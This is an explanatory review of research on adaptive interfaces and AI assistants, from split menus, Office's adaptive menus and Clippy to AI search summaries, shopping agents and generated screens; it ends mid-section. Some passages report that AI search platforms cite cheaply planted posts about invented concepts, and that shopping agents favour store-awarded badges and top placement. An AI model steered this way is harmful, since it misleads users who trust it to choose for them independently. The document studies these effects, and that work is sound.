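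Tsandilas and schraefel also tested a second design that shrank every name it did not highlight from 18 pixels high to three. A magnifying lens enlarged the names near the mouse pointer. When the suggestions were always right, people were slightly faster with this design than with plain highlighting, because the shorter list meant they moved the mouse less. As accuracy fell, they slowed down more with the shrinking design than with plain highlighting, because the name they needed was often tiny. At the two lower accuracy levels, they made 105 errors with the shrinking design and 42 with plain highlighting.

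The better design therefore depends on how often the system is wrong. Tsandilas (2007) reports in *Towards the Systematic Assessment and Design of Adaptive User Interfaces* that participants mostly preferred shrinking when they could expect accurate suggestions, and plain highlighting when they could not. He recommends that researchers always report a system's accuracy, since a comparison at one level of accuracy may not hold at another.

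This experiment had no ordinary list for comparison either. Tsandilas and schraefel argued that adaptation had helped even at 60% accuracy, because people using the slower design averaged 6.3 seconds per country, while finding an unhighlighted name in the other design took 8.73 seconds. However, the 8.73 seconds probably includes some time spent checking the highlighted names first, so an ordinary list would have been quicker. The argument fails if checking them took more than about 2.4 seconds, which seems unlikely because people could find and click a highlighted name in about that time.

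If the check took 1.5 seconds, an ordinary search would have taken about 7.2 seconds, and plain highlighting would have saved time overall if it was accurate more than roughly 25% of the time. This threshold is low because searching 50 names in random order is slow.

Mistakes are even more disruptive when software moves or hides things people know how to find. In *A Probabilistic Mental Model for Estimating Disruption*, Hui, Partridge and Boutilier used experiments with 48 people to estimate how much search time each kind of menu change initially adds. By their formulas, a person who is certain where an item belongs loses 1.6 seconds when it swaps places with its neighbour, 2.8 seconds when it moves to the top, and 8.9 seconds when the software hides it. Someone with no idea where the item was loses at most 0.2 seconds from either of the first two changes, but still loses 2.9 seconds when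 it is hidden. The losses shrink as people learn the new arrangement.

In the toolbar example, tripling the time lost on a miss from 0.6 to 1.8 seconds raises the break-even accuracy from 33% to 60%. A designer who is unsure how accurate a system will be should therefore keep the unpromoted items easy to reach.

### Word suggestions test the model

Keyboard word suggestions give a wider test because people's unaided typing speeds differ so much. In *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) had 36 people copy sentences on a computer, a tablet and a phone. They defined accuracy as the largest share of keystrokes that the suggestions could save, and gave each person suggestions that were 10%, 50% or 90% accurate.

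Without suggestions, people averaged about 76 words a minute on the computer, 35 on the tablet and 30 on the phone. With suggestions that were 90% accurate, they saved around 62% of their keystrokes on the phone but only 15% on the computer. Even these suggestions did not make them faster on the computer. Across the experiment, suggestions usually slowed people down, except for slow typists who had very accurate suggestions.

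The break-even model would predict this, since fast typists have little time to save. *A Cost–Benefit Study of Text Entry Suggestion Interaction* (2016) describes the effort that suggestions require, since people have to notice, evaluate and act on them. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) builds the same reasoning into a simulated typist that learns when a suggestion is worth the effort.

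People's reliance on suggestions also grew faster than accuracy, as it had with the toolbar. They took about 15% of the available savings when suggestions were 10% or 50% accurate, and half of the savings when suggestions were 90% accurate. Satisfaction also rose with accuracy, even where speed did not improve. People may value things other than speed, such as having a word spelled for them, so their satisfaction doesn't prove that a system saves them time.

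Heavy use doesn't make up for unpredictability either. *Typing Behavior is About More than Speed* (2023) analysed 15,162 people typing on mobile devices and found that slower typists used suggestions more often, which slowed them further. *Probability Weighting in Interactive Decisions* (Cockburn, Quinn and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence that people overuse bad assistance and underuse good assistance. So people adjust to a system's accuracy, but they don't reliably stop using it when that accuracy falls below their own break-even point.

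### What changes when nobody knows the right answer

Three features of the 2008 experiment limit how far its result applies to AI systems. The first is that people using the split interface could fall back on the ordinary menus. When a system replaces the whole list or acts on the user's behalf, the user also has to notice any error and undo it, if that is possible.

The random toolbar was also an odd stand-in for an AI model because its behaviour had no pattern, so practice could not have helped people anticipate it. People who work with an AI model for months may learn what it is bad at, which would make it somewhat more predictable to them. On the other hand, the toolbar's misses were minor and came up in routine clicks, while an AI model's errors may be concentrated in unusual requests, where its user is least able to catch them. An experiment lasting less than an hour cannot show which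 effect is larger.

The most serious limit is that "accurate" meant matching a picture on the screen. Participants found out within seconds whether the toolbar had the right button. This feedback probably explains why their estimates of its accuracy averaged 50.0% and 69.0% when the true values were 50% and 70%. Feedback doesn't always lead to accurate estimates, however. In the country lists, nine of the 12 participants thought that the 60% accurate system had failed more than half the time, perhaps because long searches were easier to remember.

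A person choosing a holiday or asking for advice has no such picture to match. In the toolbar model, a miss takes extra time because the user notices it and then finds the right item. Suppose users accept whatever the system offers. If the system is 70% accurate, the earlier numbers imply that they would take 1.8 seconds per choice, compared with an average of 2.34 seconds for users who check. They would look faster and more willing to use the system, but 30% of their choices would be wrong.

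*Just-In-Time Objectives* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to infer a user's objective from what they are doing, then generates tools and options to serve it. Researchers have no earlier target to compare the inferred objective against. They could ask users whether it was right, but people who have just read a plausible objective may adopt it as their own.

### Predictions for opaque AI models

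The toolbar results suggest that people will work faster with a capable but opaque AI model than with a simpler system whose rule they understand, and will prefer the model, as long as it is clearly more accurate and its mistakes are easy to spot and ignore. Gajos and Weld (2008), in *Usable AI*, drew a similar lesson for machine learning, adding that an equally accurate algorithm that seemed more predictable would be better still. Evidence that people did better with the understandable system, despite an accuracy gap as large as the one in 2008, would count against this prediction.

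Users will probably also come to use the model for more of their choices than its gain in accuracy alone would explain, while remaining unsure when it will fail. This is harmless when they can check answers at a glance, but risky when checking is slow, because people who cannot tell which answers need checking must either check them all or accept some errors.

For choices with no known target, the experiments support only the prediction that people will accept more from a system that seems to have been right before. The experiments don't show whether people's choices will be any better.

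## Who should control the changes, the system or the user?

Microsoft Office 2000 gave millions of people an adaptive interface. The press had begun to call Office "bloated", and the previous version had 4,500 commands. Steven Sinofsky, a Microsoft executive who worked on Office, writes in Hardcore Software's *052. Alleviating Bloatware, First Attempt* that his team didn't dare delete commands that somebody was using. Instead, it hid the less popular ones and let the software select which to show each person.

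*An Evaluation of a Multiple Interface Design Solution for Bloated Software* (McGrenere, Baecker and Booth, 2002) describes how the adaptive menus worked. A menu first opened in a short form. The long form appeared if the user waited a few seconds with the mouse in the menu or clicked an arrow at the bottom. A command chosen from the long menu was added to the short one the next time the menu opened, and was removed if the user went long enough without using it. Users could turn the feature off or erase the software's record of their habits, but they could not view or correct that record.

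Jensen Harris, who worked on the design that replaced these menus, explains in Microsoft's *Combating the Perception of Bloat* why they failed. People's needs varied so much that no short menu suited everyone at the start. Someone who couldn't find a command in the short menu had to expand it and read from the top again, because the hidden commands reappeared between the visible ones to preserve the order people knew. The menus also seemed random because commands came and went as the software updated its predictions.

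According to Sinofsky, company IT departments also objected that a support worker on the phone could not be sure which commands the caller was looking at.

In Microsoft's *The End of Personalized Menus* (2006), Harris writes that most customers turned off Office's personalized menus, especially in companies. Harris announced in January 2006 that Microsoft was switching them off by default for the next version of Office, although people who liked them could still switch them on.

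In the 2006 toolbar experiment, expert users were faster with a split interface than with unchanged toolbars, even though the split interface often promoted the wrong items. Harris's conclusion that automatic customisation is usually worse than none unless it is perfect is therefore too strong. It applies much better to designs that hide items, because people lose far more time when a familiar item is hidden than when it is moved.

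### Six weeks with two versions of Word

McGrenere and colleagues built an alternative, a version of Word in which the user made all the changes. It had a Full Interface with every command, a Personal Interface that started with only six, and a button for switching between them. Users could add any other commands they wanted to the Personal Interface, where each command kept its usual place in the order.

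Twenty experienced Word users tried a new version of Word at work for four weeks, with the adaptive menus turned off. Half were "feature-keen", meaning they liked software with many functions, and half were "feature-shy". The researchers then removed the new version without warning and left participants with Word 2000 and its adaptive menus for two weeks.

Most people customised the interface. Of the 19 with complete records, 14 spent at least half their word-processing time in the Personal Interface, and those 14 had added every command they used on at least half of their working days. People found its menus and toolbars easier to navigate than those in Word 2000. Feature-shy people also felt more in control with it, while feature-keen people noticed no significant difference. Both groups felt less in control when they lost it.

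At the end of the study, 13 of the 20 participants ranked the customised version above Word 2000 both with and without adaptive menus. Nine ranked the adaptive menus above ordinary full menus, and seven of those nine were feature-keen.

Seven people had used the short menus but had to be told that the menus were adapting to them. Until then, they could hardly have known that there was something to turn off or reset. Six of the seven were feature-shy, and McGrenere and colleagues suggest that not knowing about the adaptation added to their dislike of it.

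Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2004) argued in *What Role Can Adaptive Support Play in an Adaptable System?* that the study does not show that users should be in control. McGrenere was an author of both papers, so this was partly self-criticism. The study compared a carefully designed adaptable interface with an adaptive one that had known flaws, and everyone used them in the same order. The interfaces also differed in other ways. For example, the adaptable interface had a button that immediately brought up the full menus, while the adaptive one made people wait or click an arrow inside each menu.

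The ratings weaken the objection about order. If people had just got better at Word over the six weeks, their ratings for navigation and control should have kept rising after they went back to the old menus, but those ratings fell. People may have given lower ratings because they were annoyed at losing something they had spent a month setting up. The study is good evidence that this adaptable design beat those adaptive menus, but weak evidence about whether the system or the user should control changes in general.

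### How often do people customise?

An adaptable interface only helps people who adapt it. Mackay's *Triggers and Barriers to Customizing Software* (1991) followed 51 MIT staff members, from secretaries to systems programmers, for four months. All of them could change nearly everything about their software. The most common reason they gave for not doing so was lack of time, cited by 63%. Another 33% said the software was too hard to modify. People who cited lack of time often meant that they didn't know how long a change would take and were unwilling to find out.

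When people did customise, they often did so to stop their software from changing. After an upgrade, 43% had altered the new software to make it behave like the old version. Mackay also found that, unless something prompted them later, people were most likely to customise when they first learned a program, which is when they know least about what they will need.

*User Customization of a Word Processor* gives a much more optimistic picture. Page, Johnsgard and colleagues (1996) collected the settings of 101 WordPerfect users and found that 92% had changed something. The heaviest users had changed the most. But what people changed depended on how easy it was. Of all 101 users, 77% had customised the Button Bar, a visible strip of buttons that was simple to edit, while only 4% had changed the pull-down menus. Part of that gap may be because people had less reason to change the menus. Still,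 any estimate of whether people will customise has to consider what they would be changing and how many steps it takes.

Bunt and colleagues estimated whether customising an interface saves more time than it takes. They simulated people of different skill using the two-interface version of Word, with standard estimates of the time it takes to search a menu, point and click. Customising took four clicks to begin and end, plus two for each command. In most cases the simulated person recovered the time spent customising before doing the same task twenty times. Novices often gained immediately because long menus slow them down most.

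The simulation assumed that people knew exactly which commands they would need. For a letter that uses eight commands, adding all eight at the start takes 20 clicks, while adding each one when it is needed takes 48. But newcomers don't know in advance which commands they will need, and by the time they do, they may have stopped customising.

People are also slow to undo what they have set up. In Microsoft's *Designing Against a Degrading Experience*, Harris reports visiting offices and seeing screens crowded with toolbars that had opened for one task and never gone away. The office workers didn't know why the toolbars were there, but feared that closing one would lose the tools on it. However, 44% of the WordPerfect users had removed buttons from the bar. Removing a button that the manufacturer chose may feel safer than removing one you once wanted, or people may have found it easier.

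### The system proposes and the user decides

If users lack the time and knowledge to customise an interface, the system can suggest changes and let them decide. Bunt, Conati and McGrenere (2007), in *Supporting Interface Customization using a Mixed-Initiative Approach*, added suggestions to the two-interface version of Word. The suggestions appeared only after the user chose to customise. The program marked the recommended commands in yellow, and the user could add them one at a time, accept them all with a button, or ignore them.

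The program recommended a command when having it in the Personal Interface would save more time than it added elsewhere. Suppose someone will use a command ten times, and each use saves two seconds because they don't have to switch interfaces, for a total of 20 seconds. If the longer menu adds 0.05 seconds to each of 100 other selections, they lose five seconds, so the command is worth adding. If they will use the command only once, they save two seconds and lose five, so the program doesn't recommend it.

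Twelve people did two sets of word-processing tasks, one with suggestions and one without. Eight of them customised both times, and seven of those eight preferred having the suggestions. They spent 66 seconds customising with suggestions and 95 without. Including that time, the tasks took them about 28 minutes with suggestions and 30 without, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

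People who received suggestions added 96% of the commands that the program recommended. Those who customised without suggestions added 78% of the commands it would have recommended, and more of the commands it would not have recommended.

The suggestions were very good because the researchers had told the program which commands the tasks required and how well each person knew them. It was therefore sensible to accept nearly every suggestion, and the experiment can't show whether people would have caught bad advice. There are reasons to doubt that they would have. Nobody pressed the button that offered the program's reasons, yet those who had customised with suggestions gave an average of 4 out of 5 to the statement that they understood why the program recommended what it did. Nobody deleted a command, either. One person who had used the button to accept everything lost track of what she had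 added, and went back into the customising screen seven times without changing anything.

In a later study, *Understanding the Utility of Rationale in a Mixed-Initiative System for GUI Customization*, Bunt, McGrenere and Conati compared versions of a system with and without explanations. They found that many users wanted the explanations and trusted the system more with them, while others had no use for them.

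So the compromise gave people a better interface in less time, and they liked it. But they were now approving a list of suggested commands instead of choosing the commands themselves. That is a good trade for a word processor with accurate suggestions. It would be a worse one if the suggestions were poor or someone else benefited from them.

### When to act, ask or wait

In that experiment the user always made the first move. A system that makes the first move has to decide whether to act, ask or stay silent. The simple version of Horvitz's 1999 rule, given earlier, compared the benefits and harms of acting with those of doing nothing. The full version gives a value to each of the four combinations of whether the user wants help and whether the system acts.

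As an example, let a wanted action be worth 1 and an unwanted one −1. Doing nothing is worth 0 if the user wanted help and 0.5 if they did not, because being left in peace has some value. If *p* is the probability that the user wants help, acting is worth *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, and doing nothing is worth 0.5 × (1 − *p*). Acting is better when

2*p* − 1 > 0.5 − 0.5*p*, which means *p* > 0.6.

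If an unwanted action is worse, with a value of −4, for example, acting is better only when 5*p* − 4 > 0.5 − 0.5*p*, so the threshold rises to about 0.82. Horvitz put his values on a scale from 0 to 1, but stretching or shifting the scale does not change the threshold.

The right threshold for acting changes from moment to moment. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when somebody is concentrating on another task, so the threshold should be higher then. A person in a hurry loses more if the system fails to help, which lowers the threshold. For example, if doing nothing when help is wanted is worth −1 instead of 0, the original threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.43.

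Asking is usually worth less than acting correctly and more than acting wrongly. A question might be worth 0.7 if the user wants help and, if they don't, 0.2 on an ordinary day or −0.5 when they are concentrating. The system should then wait when *p* is low, act when it is high, and ask in between. The table gives the two thresholds for three made-up cases.

| Case | Unwanted action | Unwanted question | Wait below | Act above |
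| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistakes are minor | −1 | 0.2 | 30% | 80% |
| Mistakes are serious | −4 | 0.2 | 30% | 93% |
| Mistakes are serious and the user is concentrating | −4 | −0.5 | 59% | 92% |

When mistakes are serious, the system should ask the user about many changes it would otherwise make on its own. If questions are also unwelcome, it should skip many of them and change nothing.

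Horvitz's scheduling program, LookOut, also tried to time its help well. He measured how long people read an e-mail before opening their calendars and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point, so he had LookOut wait accordingly. If it asked a question and got no answer, it displayed an apology and disappeared, after a delay that depended on how likely it estimated the person was to want help. When it couldn't reliably identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. This last idea deserves more attention than the formula gets, because users have less to undo if a system does less when it is uncertain.

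LookOut let users set the thresholds themselves. Given what Mackay found, most people would probably have kept the defaults, so how often LookOut interrupted them would have depended on the designer's guess about how much interruptions bothered them.

### The Office Assistant

Office 97 came with an animated character, a paper clip by default, that watched what people did and offered help. Users called it Clippy. Sinofsky gives its history in Hardcore Software's *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*, which takes its title from Bill Gates's description of the idea. The team wanted it to act like the office colleague who knows the software and can see over your shoulder where you went wrong. Microsoft Research supplied a method that used people's recent actions to estimate what they were trying to do.

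Deciding when to interrupt was the hardest part. Sinofsky considers the real mistake to be the prompt that appeared when someone opened a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. The Assistant told them they seemed to be writing a letter and offered to help.

The Assistant was nearly always right that the person was writing a letter, but the probability in Horvitz's rule is the probability that the person wants help, and most people who have just begun a letter know how to continue. Suppose that 95% of those who typed "Dear" were writing a letter and that a fifth of letter-writers wanted help. Then *p* is 0.19, and by the table the Assistant should have done nothing in all three cases. Accepting the offer also brought little benefit, because it opened a complicated series of forms with options that mostly went unused. Word already advertised the same feature in a yellow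 bar at the top of the screen, which people could ignore.

The people involved disagree about what went wrong with the Assistant as a whole. Sinofsky thinks the artificial intelligence of the time was inadequate for a product with so many commands. He complains that a Microsoft researcher who contributed the method later told *The Economist* that the product had not used enough of it. Better estimates might have fixed the letter prompt, but they would not have simplified the forms behind it.

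Some of the annoyance came from features that were usually right. Office also corrected spelling and started numbered lists automatically. In Hardcore Software's *078. A Tour of “Ye Olde Museum Of Office Past”*, Sinofsky recalls that his team began to wonder whether one wrong guess in 100 was enough to make such a feature seem always wrong. Horvitz's rule would forbid acting at 99% certainty only if an unwanted action did more than 99 times as much harm as a wanted one did good, which is hard to believe of a numbered list. More likely, people remember the failures and overlook the successes, as they seemed to do in the country-list experiment.

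Microsoft also tried a box that people could tick to stop a panel or prompt from appearing again. Sinofsky now advises against such boxes. A user who ticked one in irritation had almost no chance of finding where to undo that choice, and the software couldn't bring back the panel or prompt without overriding the user.

Microsoft removed the Assistant from Office for good in the 2007 version. Harris notes in Microsoft's *New Rectangles to the Rescue?* that users would have no option to turn it back on. Reviewers had hated it almost unanimously, but Microsoft's *More about learning from the past* reports that the company was still getting letters from people who loved "the little guy". Those people lost the feature because others found it annoying.

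### Control that people value but seldom use

People want to keep options they don't use. In *The Design and Evaluation of Multiple Interfaces*, McGrenere (2002) found that many of 53 Word users wanted their unused commands tucked away, but most were uncomfortable with losing them. In the six-week study, six of the 13 people who liked the customised version best worked only in their Personal Interface, with the full interface one click away. In Findlater and McGrenere's 2004 experiment, more people preferred the menu they could change than the one that was fastest on average.

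People will therefore probably rate AI assistants higher when they can inspect, refuse and reverse what the assistants do, even if they rarely do so. This prediction is fairly safe for people who know they have this control. It would be wrong if users were just as satisfied with an equally capable assistant that they could not overrule.

A settings page alone will therefore protect few people from an assistant that chooses badly for them. To use it, they have to know that the system is adapting, suspect that it is harming them, find the setting and think it worth the time. Legal rights to opt out of profiling may protect few people for the same reasons.

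I expect people to switch off an AI feature that gets in their way but leave on one that narrows their choices without their noticing. Most Office 2000 customers turned off the adaptive menus, but those menus annoyed people several times a day, and in companies an IT department could turn them off for everyone. A shopping assistant that leaves out the best sweater doesn't annoy the shopper, who never learns of it.

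Controls are more likely to protect people when they appear on the screen where people make the choice, as the WordPerfect Button Bar did, or when the system asks before doing something with serious consequences. This prediction would be wrong if many people adjusted an assistant's settings without an annoyance or reminder to prompt them.

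## What do people stop noticing when the system selects for them?

People can't object to an omission they don't know about. Feature awareness is how much users know about the functions or options they have not been using. In *Evaluating Reduced-Functionality Interfaces According to Feature Findability and Awareness*, Findlater and McGrenere (2007) reviewed earlier tests of simplified interfaces and found none that had measured feature awareness. Those tests had mostly measured what they call findability, which is how quickly someone can locate a function they know exists.

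### A memory test for commands nobody used

Findlater and McGrenere made three versions of Microsoft PowerPoint. The full version had 260 commands. The minimal version had only the 44 that at least eight out of ten frequent users said they used. The marked version also allowed only those 44, but still showed most of the blocked commands, with a small "x" beside them.

Thirty PowerPoint novices, ten for each version, spent about 15 minutes following instructions to edit a short presentation. Everyone then spent about 26 minutes on a longer task in the full version. Finally, they were given a list of 25 commands and ticked the ones they definitely remembered. Twenty were real commands that neither task had required, and the other five, such as "Assign Slide Manager", did not exist.

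The invented commands corrected for guessing, since somebody who ticked everything would otherwise get full marks. The score is the percentage of real commands ticked minus the percentage of invented commands ticked. Someone who ticked ten of the 20 real commands and one of the five invented ones would score 50% − 20% = 30%, the equivalent of remembering six commands. Findlater and McGrenere counted negative scores as zero.

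| Version used first | Real commands ticked | Invented commands ticked | Average corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 46% | 10% | 36% (7.1 of 20) |
| Marked | 43% | 12% | 31% (6.2 of 20) |
| Minimal | 36% | 24% | 16% (3.1 of 20) |

People who started with the minimal version scored less than half as much on the test as people who used the full version throughout, even though they had spent nearly half an hour with the full version by then. Yet the minimal version did well on the usual measures. People found commands faster with it than with the full version during the first task, and nine of the ten who used it wanted to keep it.

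The memory result is less reliable than the averages suggest, because more of the gap came from ticking invented commands than from missing real ones, and the list had only five invented commands, so each wrong tick lowered a person's score by 20 percentage points. The lower awareness also did no measurable harm in the second task, when everyone had to find 18 advanced commands for the first time and the people who had started with the minimal version were no slower. Findlater and McGrenere suspected that these commands took so long to find that a small difference would not show up among 30 people.

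### Accurate menus with nothing hidden

In the PowerPoint study, the experimenters had removed or blocked the commands. Findlater and McGrenere (2008) later tested adaptive menus with 36 people on small and desktop-sized screens, in *Impact of screen size on performance, awareness, and user satisfaction*. These menus moved the items people were likely to choose to the top and hid nothing. Their predictions were correct either 50% or 78% of the time, according to *Personalization*, Cisternas's lecture slides on this research.

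The more accurate menus improved speed and satisfaction, especially on the small screen. *Ephemeral Adaptation*, by Findlater, Moffatt and colleagues, attributes the benefit there to less scrolling. But people who used the more accurate menus were less aware of the other items, and Cisternas adds that awareness was also lower on the small screen. So people can lose track of items that are still in the menu because they seldom have to read that far. Gajos and colleagues found in their 2008 toolbar experiment that higher accuracy also leads people to use the promoted items more. They then have fewer occasions to notice anything else.

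In their third study, published in 2010, Findlater and McGrenere looked for a practical drawback. Thirty people each used a fixed menu, a less accurate adaptive menu and a more accurate one. After a training period, the researchers timed them selecting items they had not used before. They also added three items to the fixed menu so that it would not have the advantage of being shorter. This time awareness did affect speed. Findlater and Gajos report that high accuracy made people worse at the new tasks.

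Giving users control does not necessarily prevent the problem. In Findlater's *Supporting feature awareness and improving performance with personalized graphical user interfaces* (2009), the trade-off first came up in interviews with long-term users of software they could customise themselves.

### Why speed and satisfaction miss the cost

In a timed menu experiment, researchers tell people what to select, so the experiment can't measure the time people lose by not knowing that something exists. Satisfaction ratings have a similar limitation, because people can only rate what they have come across.

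Suppose an accurate menu saves someone half a second on each of 20 selections a day, or about 42 minutes over 250 working days. If the same menu keeps them from noticing a command that would have saved five minutes a week, they lose more than four hours over 50 weeks. They would still be faster with the menu in a timed test of their usual commands, and they would probably still prefer it.

How much awareness matters depends on the person and the program. Findlater and Gajos suggest that it matters more in software people are meant to master, such as a complex programming tool, and that speed on the main tasks may matter more in software they use only occasionally.

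### What people click when a summary comes first

Google's AI Overviews place a short generated answer on the search page, usually above the ordinary results. More than 2 billion people encounter them, according to a Google figure quoted in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026). The ordinary results are still there further down, so the paper goes a little too far when it describes the user as seeing "a summary, not a list of sources to choose from". An AI Overview is quite like a split menu, with the system's selection at the top and everything else below.

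Few people click through to other pages when Google shows an AI summary with its search results. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to results pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the summary on 1% of visits to pages with one. They also ended their browsing session more often after seeing a page with a summary (26% versus 16%). Google shows summaries more often for long searches and for questions, but the differences remained after the researchers accounted for the wording of the search and each person's habits.

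Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested whether the summaries cause the drop in clicks. They had 1,065 people in the United States install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed the AI Overviews and moved the other results up. When Google produced an overview, people who could see it clicked on ordinary results 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 times for people whose extension removed it. That is a fall of about 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. The overviews did not change how often people searched or clicked on advertisements.

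The two groups were equally satisfied with their searches, and participants generally did not recognise what the experimenters had changed. A third group did notice, because the extension sent all their searches to AI Mode, Google's conversational interface. Many of them dropped out, and many tried to get round it by installing other extensions.

A second experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, also found that AI in search reduces visits to publishers without improving users' experience, judging by the title given in Lazuk's *Examining New Research* (2026).

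Satisfaction ratings in Agarwal and Sen's experiment therefore didn't reflect the drop of more than a third in the number of pages people opened. This drop doesn't prove that readers lost anything, since the summary may have answered their question. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of awareness, because people can notice a result without opening it. But someone who reads only the summary will rarely find out that another page disagreed with it.

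They are also unlikely to find out how a source got into the summary. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight of ten AI search platforms cited planted posts about a made-up concept within seven days. A vendor also published posts about an invented research topic for $14, and one platform cited a post within an hour. An outsider needed very little money or skill to influence what the systems selected, although an invented concept is the easiest case because no genuine pages compete with the planted ones.

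### What shopping agents pick

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) estimates how the features of a product listing affect which product an AI agent chooses. It covers roughly 4,000 choices for each version of the agent's instructions. One feature was an "Overall Pick" badge, which marks a product as recommended.

The estimates are coefficients in a statistical model. Suppose an agent is equally likely to pick either of two products, and one of them then receives the badge. The coefficient for the badge in August 2025 was 1.897, which multiplies the odds of picking that product by *e*^1.897, or about 6.7. The agent would now pick it 87% of the time. The table below converts the main coefficients into odds multipliers. A figure above 1 means the feature made the agent more likely to choose the product.

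| Instructions | "Overall Pick" badge | Top row of the page | "Sponsored" tag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, August 2025 | 6.7 | 1.4 | 0.77 |
| Standard, September 2025 | 8.9 | 1.9 | 0.80 |
| Ignore position | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.66 |
| Ignore position and prioritise price | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.77 |

By the August estimates, the badge made up for a price about 2.4 times as high, if the model holds over so wide a range. When the agent was instructed to prioritise price, the badge made up for a price only about 4% higher.

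Following the badge can be reasonable, since it may reflect real quality. But if the store awards the badge, the agent is partly passing on the store's recommendation, while the shopper may believe the agent has compared the products independently. A place in the top row is a weaker reason to buy a product. Telling the agent to ignore position reduced its effect but didn't eliminate it, and shoppers would need to know about the problem to think of giving that instruction.

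The agents did resist some sales tactics, perhaps better than a person in a hurry would. They were less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored" and, under the standard instructions, products tagged as low in stock. These results are from 2025, and current models may respond differently to the same listings.

Shoppers who delegate the whole purchase see none of these influences. Someone could check every detail of the payment before approving a ChatGPT dot's purchase and still not learn that a similar sweater in the second row cost less.

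### Can people find what the system left out?

Someone who has overlooked a menu command may eventually need it for a task, which gives them a reason to look for it. The PowerPoint novices found such commands within an hour. A searcher who doubts an AI summary can scroll down to the ordinary results.

Someone who lets an agent buy a sweater may never get such a signal. They could search the shop themselves, but if the sweater is good enough, nothing prompts them to. The loss may be only a few dollars, but it is harder to discover than a missing command. In this respect, the menu studies are too reassuring when applied to agents.

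But unaided people also miss most of what is available. UCLA Anderson Review reports that as much as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click to a website. AI summaries can't explain all of that. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025), which uses the same browsing data as Chapekis and colleagues, reports that only 18% of all searches produced a summary, while around two-thirds led people either to browse elsewhere on Google or to leave without clicking a result.

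When people clicked more in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, the largest increases were for the first three results. So instead of Google's summary, people mostly used the top of Google's ranking, and few surveyed the web for themselves. In the Pew data, the summaries did not rely more heavily on a few big sites than the ordinary results did. Wikipedia, YouTube and Reddit supplied 15% of the sources in the summaries and 17% of those in the ordinary results.

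A good filter may even widen what people see. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 37,561 readers of *The Washington Post* in late 2024. Some readers got ordinary search results from the newspaper's archive, while others also got an AI answer above the results, citing up to five articles. The researchers measured each reader's range as an effective number of topics. Someone who divides their reading equally among five topics scores five, and someone who reads almost entirely about one topic scores close to one.

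People's reading covered an average of 4.58 topics with ordinary search and 5.55 with AI answers. The share of reading on the ten most popular topics fell from 40.7% to 36.7%. People searched 29% more often with AI answers, but the range of topics they read about was still wider after adjusting for the amount each person read.

The gain in range depends on counting an AI answer as read as soon as it appears on screen. When Lee and colleagues counted only the articles that people opened, the range for individual readers did not differ significantly between the groups, although the articles were on somewhat less popular topics. They also inferred each answer's topics from the articles it cited, so the measure can't show which parts of those articles the answer omitted. And because every article came from one newspaper, the experiment can't show whether AI answers lead people to a wider range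 of publishers.

Even so, it is good evidence that AI selection doesn't always narrow what people see. But a reader can encounter more topics than before and still know less about what the system left out, because a summary of five articles doesn't show what was in a sixth.

### The prediction

The better an AI system's selections are, the less its users will know about what it left out. People who get a good result right away have little reason to look further, so they lose chances to come across something else. They will probably be happy with the results, so satisfaction surveys will not reveal what they missed.

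The evidence for this prediction is strongest for menus, because Findlater and McGrenere varied accuracy directly and tested what people remembered. The search experiments show that people open fewer pages when a summary is present, but they do not compare better summaries with worse ones. For shopping agents the prediction is an inference, though a recognition test could check it. Researchers could give people shortlists of different quality from the same shop, let them browse the rest, and later show them a list of omitted and invented products and ask which they remembered. The prediction would be wrong if people with the best shortlists recognised as many omitted products as everyone else.

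## Do the old findings hold when an AI model draws the screen?

The adaptive menus and toolbars in earlier experiments rearranged commands that programmers had already written. When an AI model composes the whole screen, nothing on it has to match what the user saw last time. If the older findings carry over, generated screens should help most with unfamiliar, one-off tasks and do worst in daily work. Nearly all the evidence so far is about unfamiliar, one-off tasks.

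### What OpenAI and Google have released

OpenAI began rolling out Intelligent UI to most of its paying subscribers on 7 October 2026, and to free users a day later. ChatGPT may now answer a question with a side-by-side comparison, a diagram, or a working tool such as a calculator or bill splitter. *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users* (Kanchwala, 2026) also lists buttons, forms and charts. The model can choose the format itself and can still reply in plain text.

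Companies with Enterprise accounts can decide whether their staff get Intelligent UI. When OpenAI announced the feature, it mentioned no way for individuals to turn it off, although its help index, *ChatGPT*, lists a setting that adjusts how answers are formatted. Within five days of the launch, Digital Matters' *GPT-6 and Intelligent UI in ChatGPT* (2026) was advising offices on how to tone the feature down.

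By contrast, OpenAI lets some users switch off the mobile app redesign it released on 19 November 2026, according to the Chinese edition of its release notes, *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄* (2026). Many people would probably use such a switch, judging by how the MIT staff Mackay studied responded to upgrades.

Google has offered generated tools and simulations in AI Mode since November 2025. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google Research generates interfaces of this kind. The model receives detailed instructions, examples, and tools for searching the web and making images. It writes an entire web page, and small programs then correct common mistakes in the code.

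Leviathan and colleagues contrast this with an older method in which a model fills in ready-made controls from a fixed library. A slider from a library works the same way in every answer, so people only have to learn it once, while a model that writes everything afresh may produce a slightly different slider each time. Google's researchers could keep colours and fonts consistent by adding a few lines to the instructions, but that does not keep anything in the same place. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which method ChatGPT uses.

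### Do people prefer generated screens?

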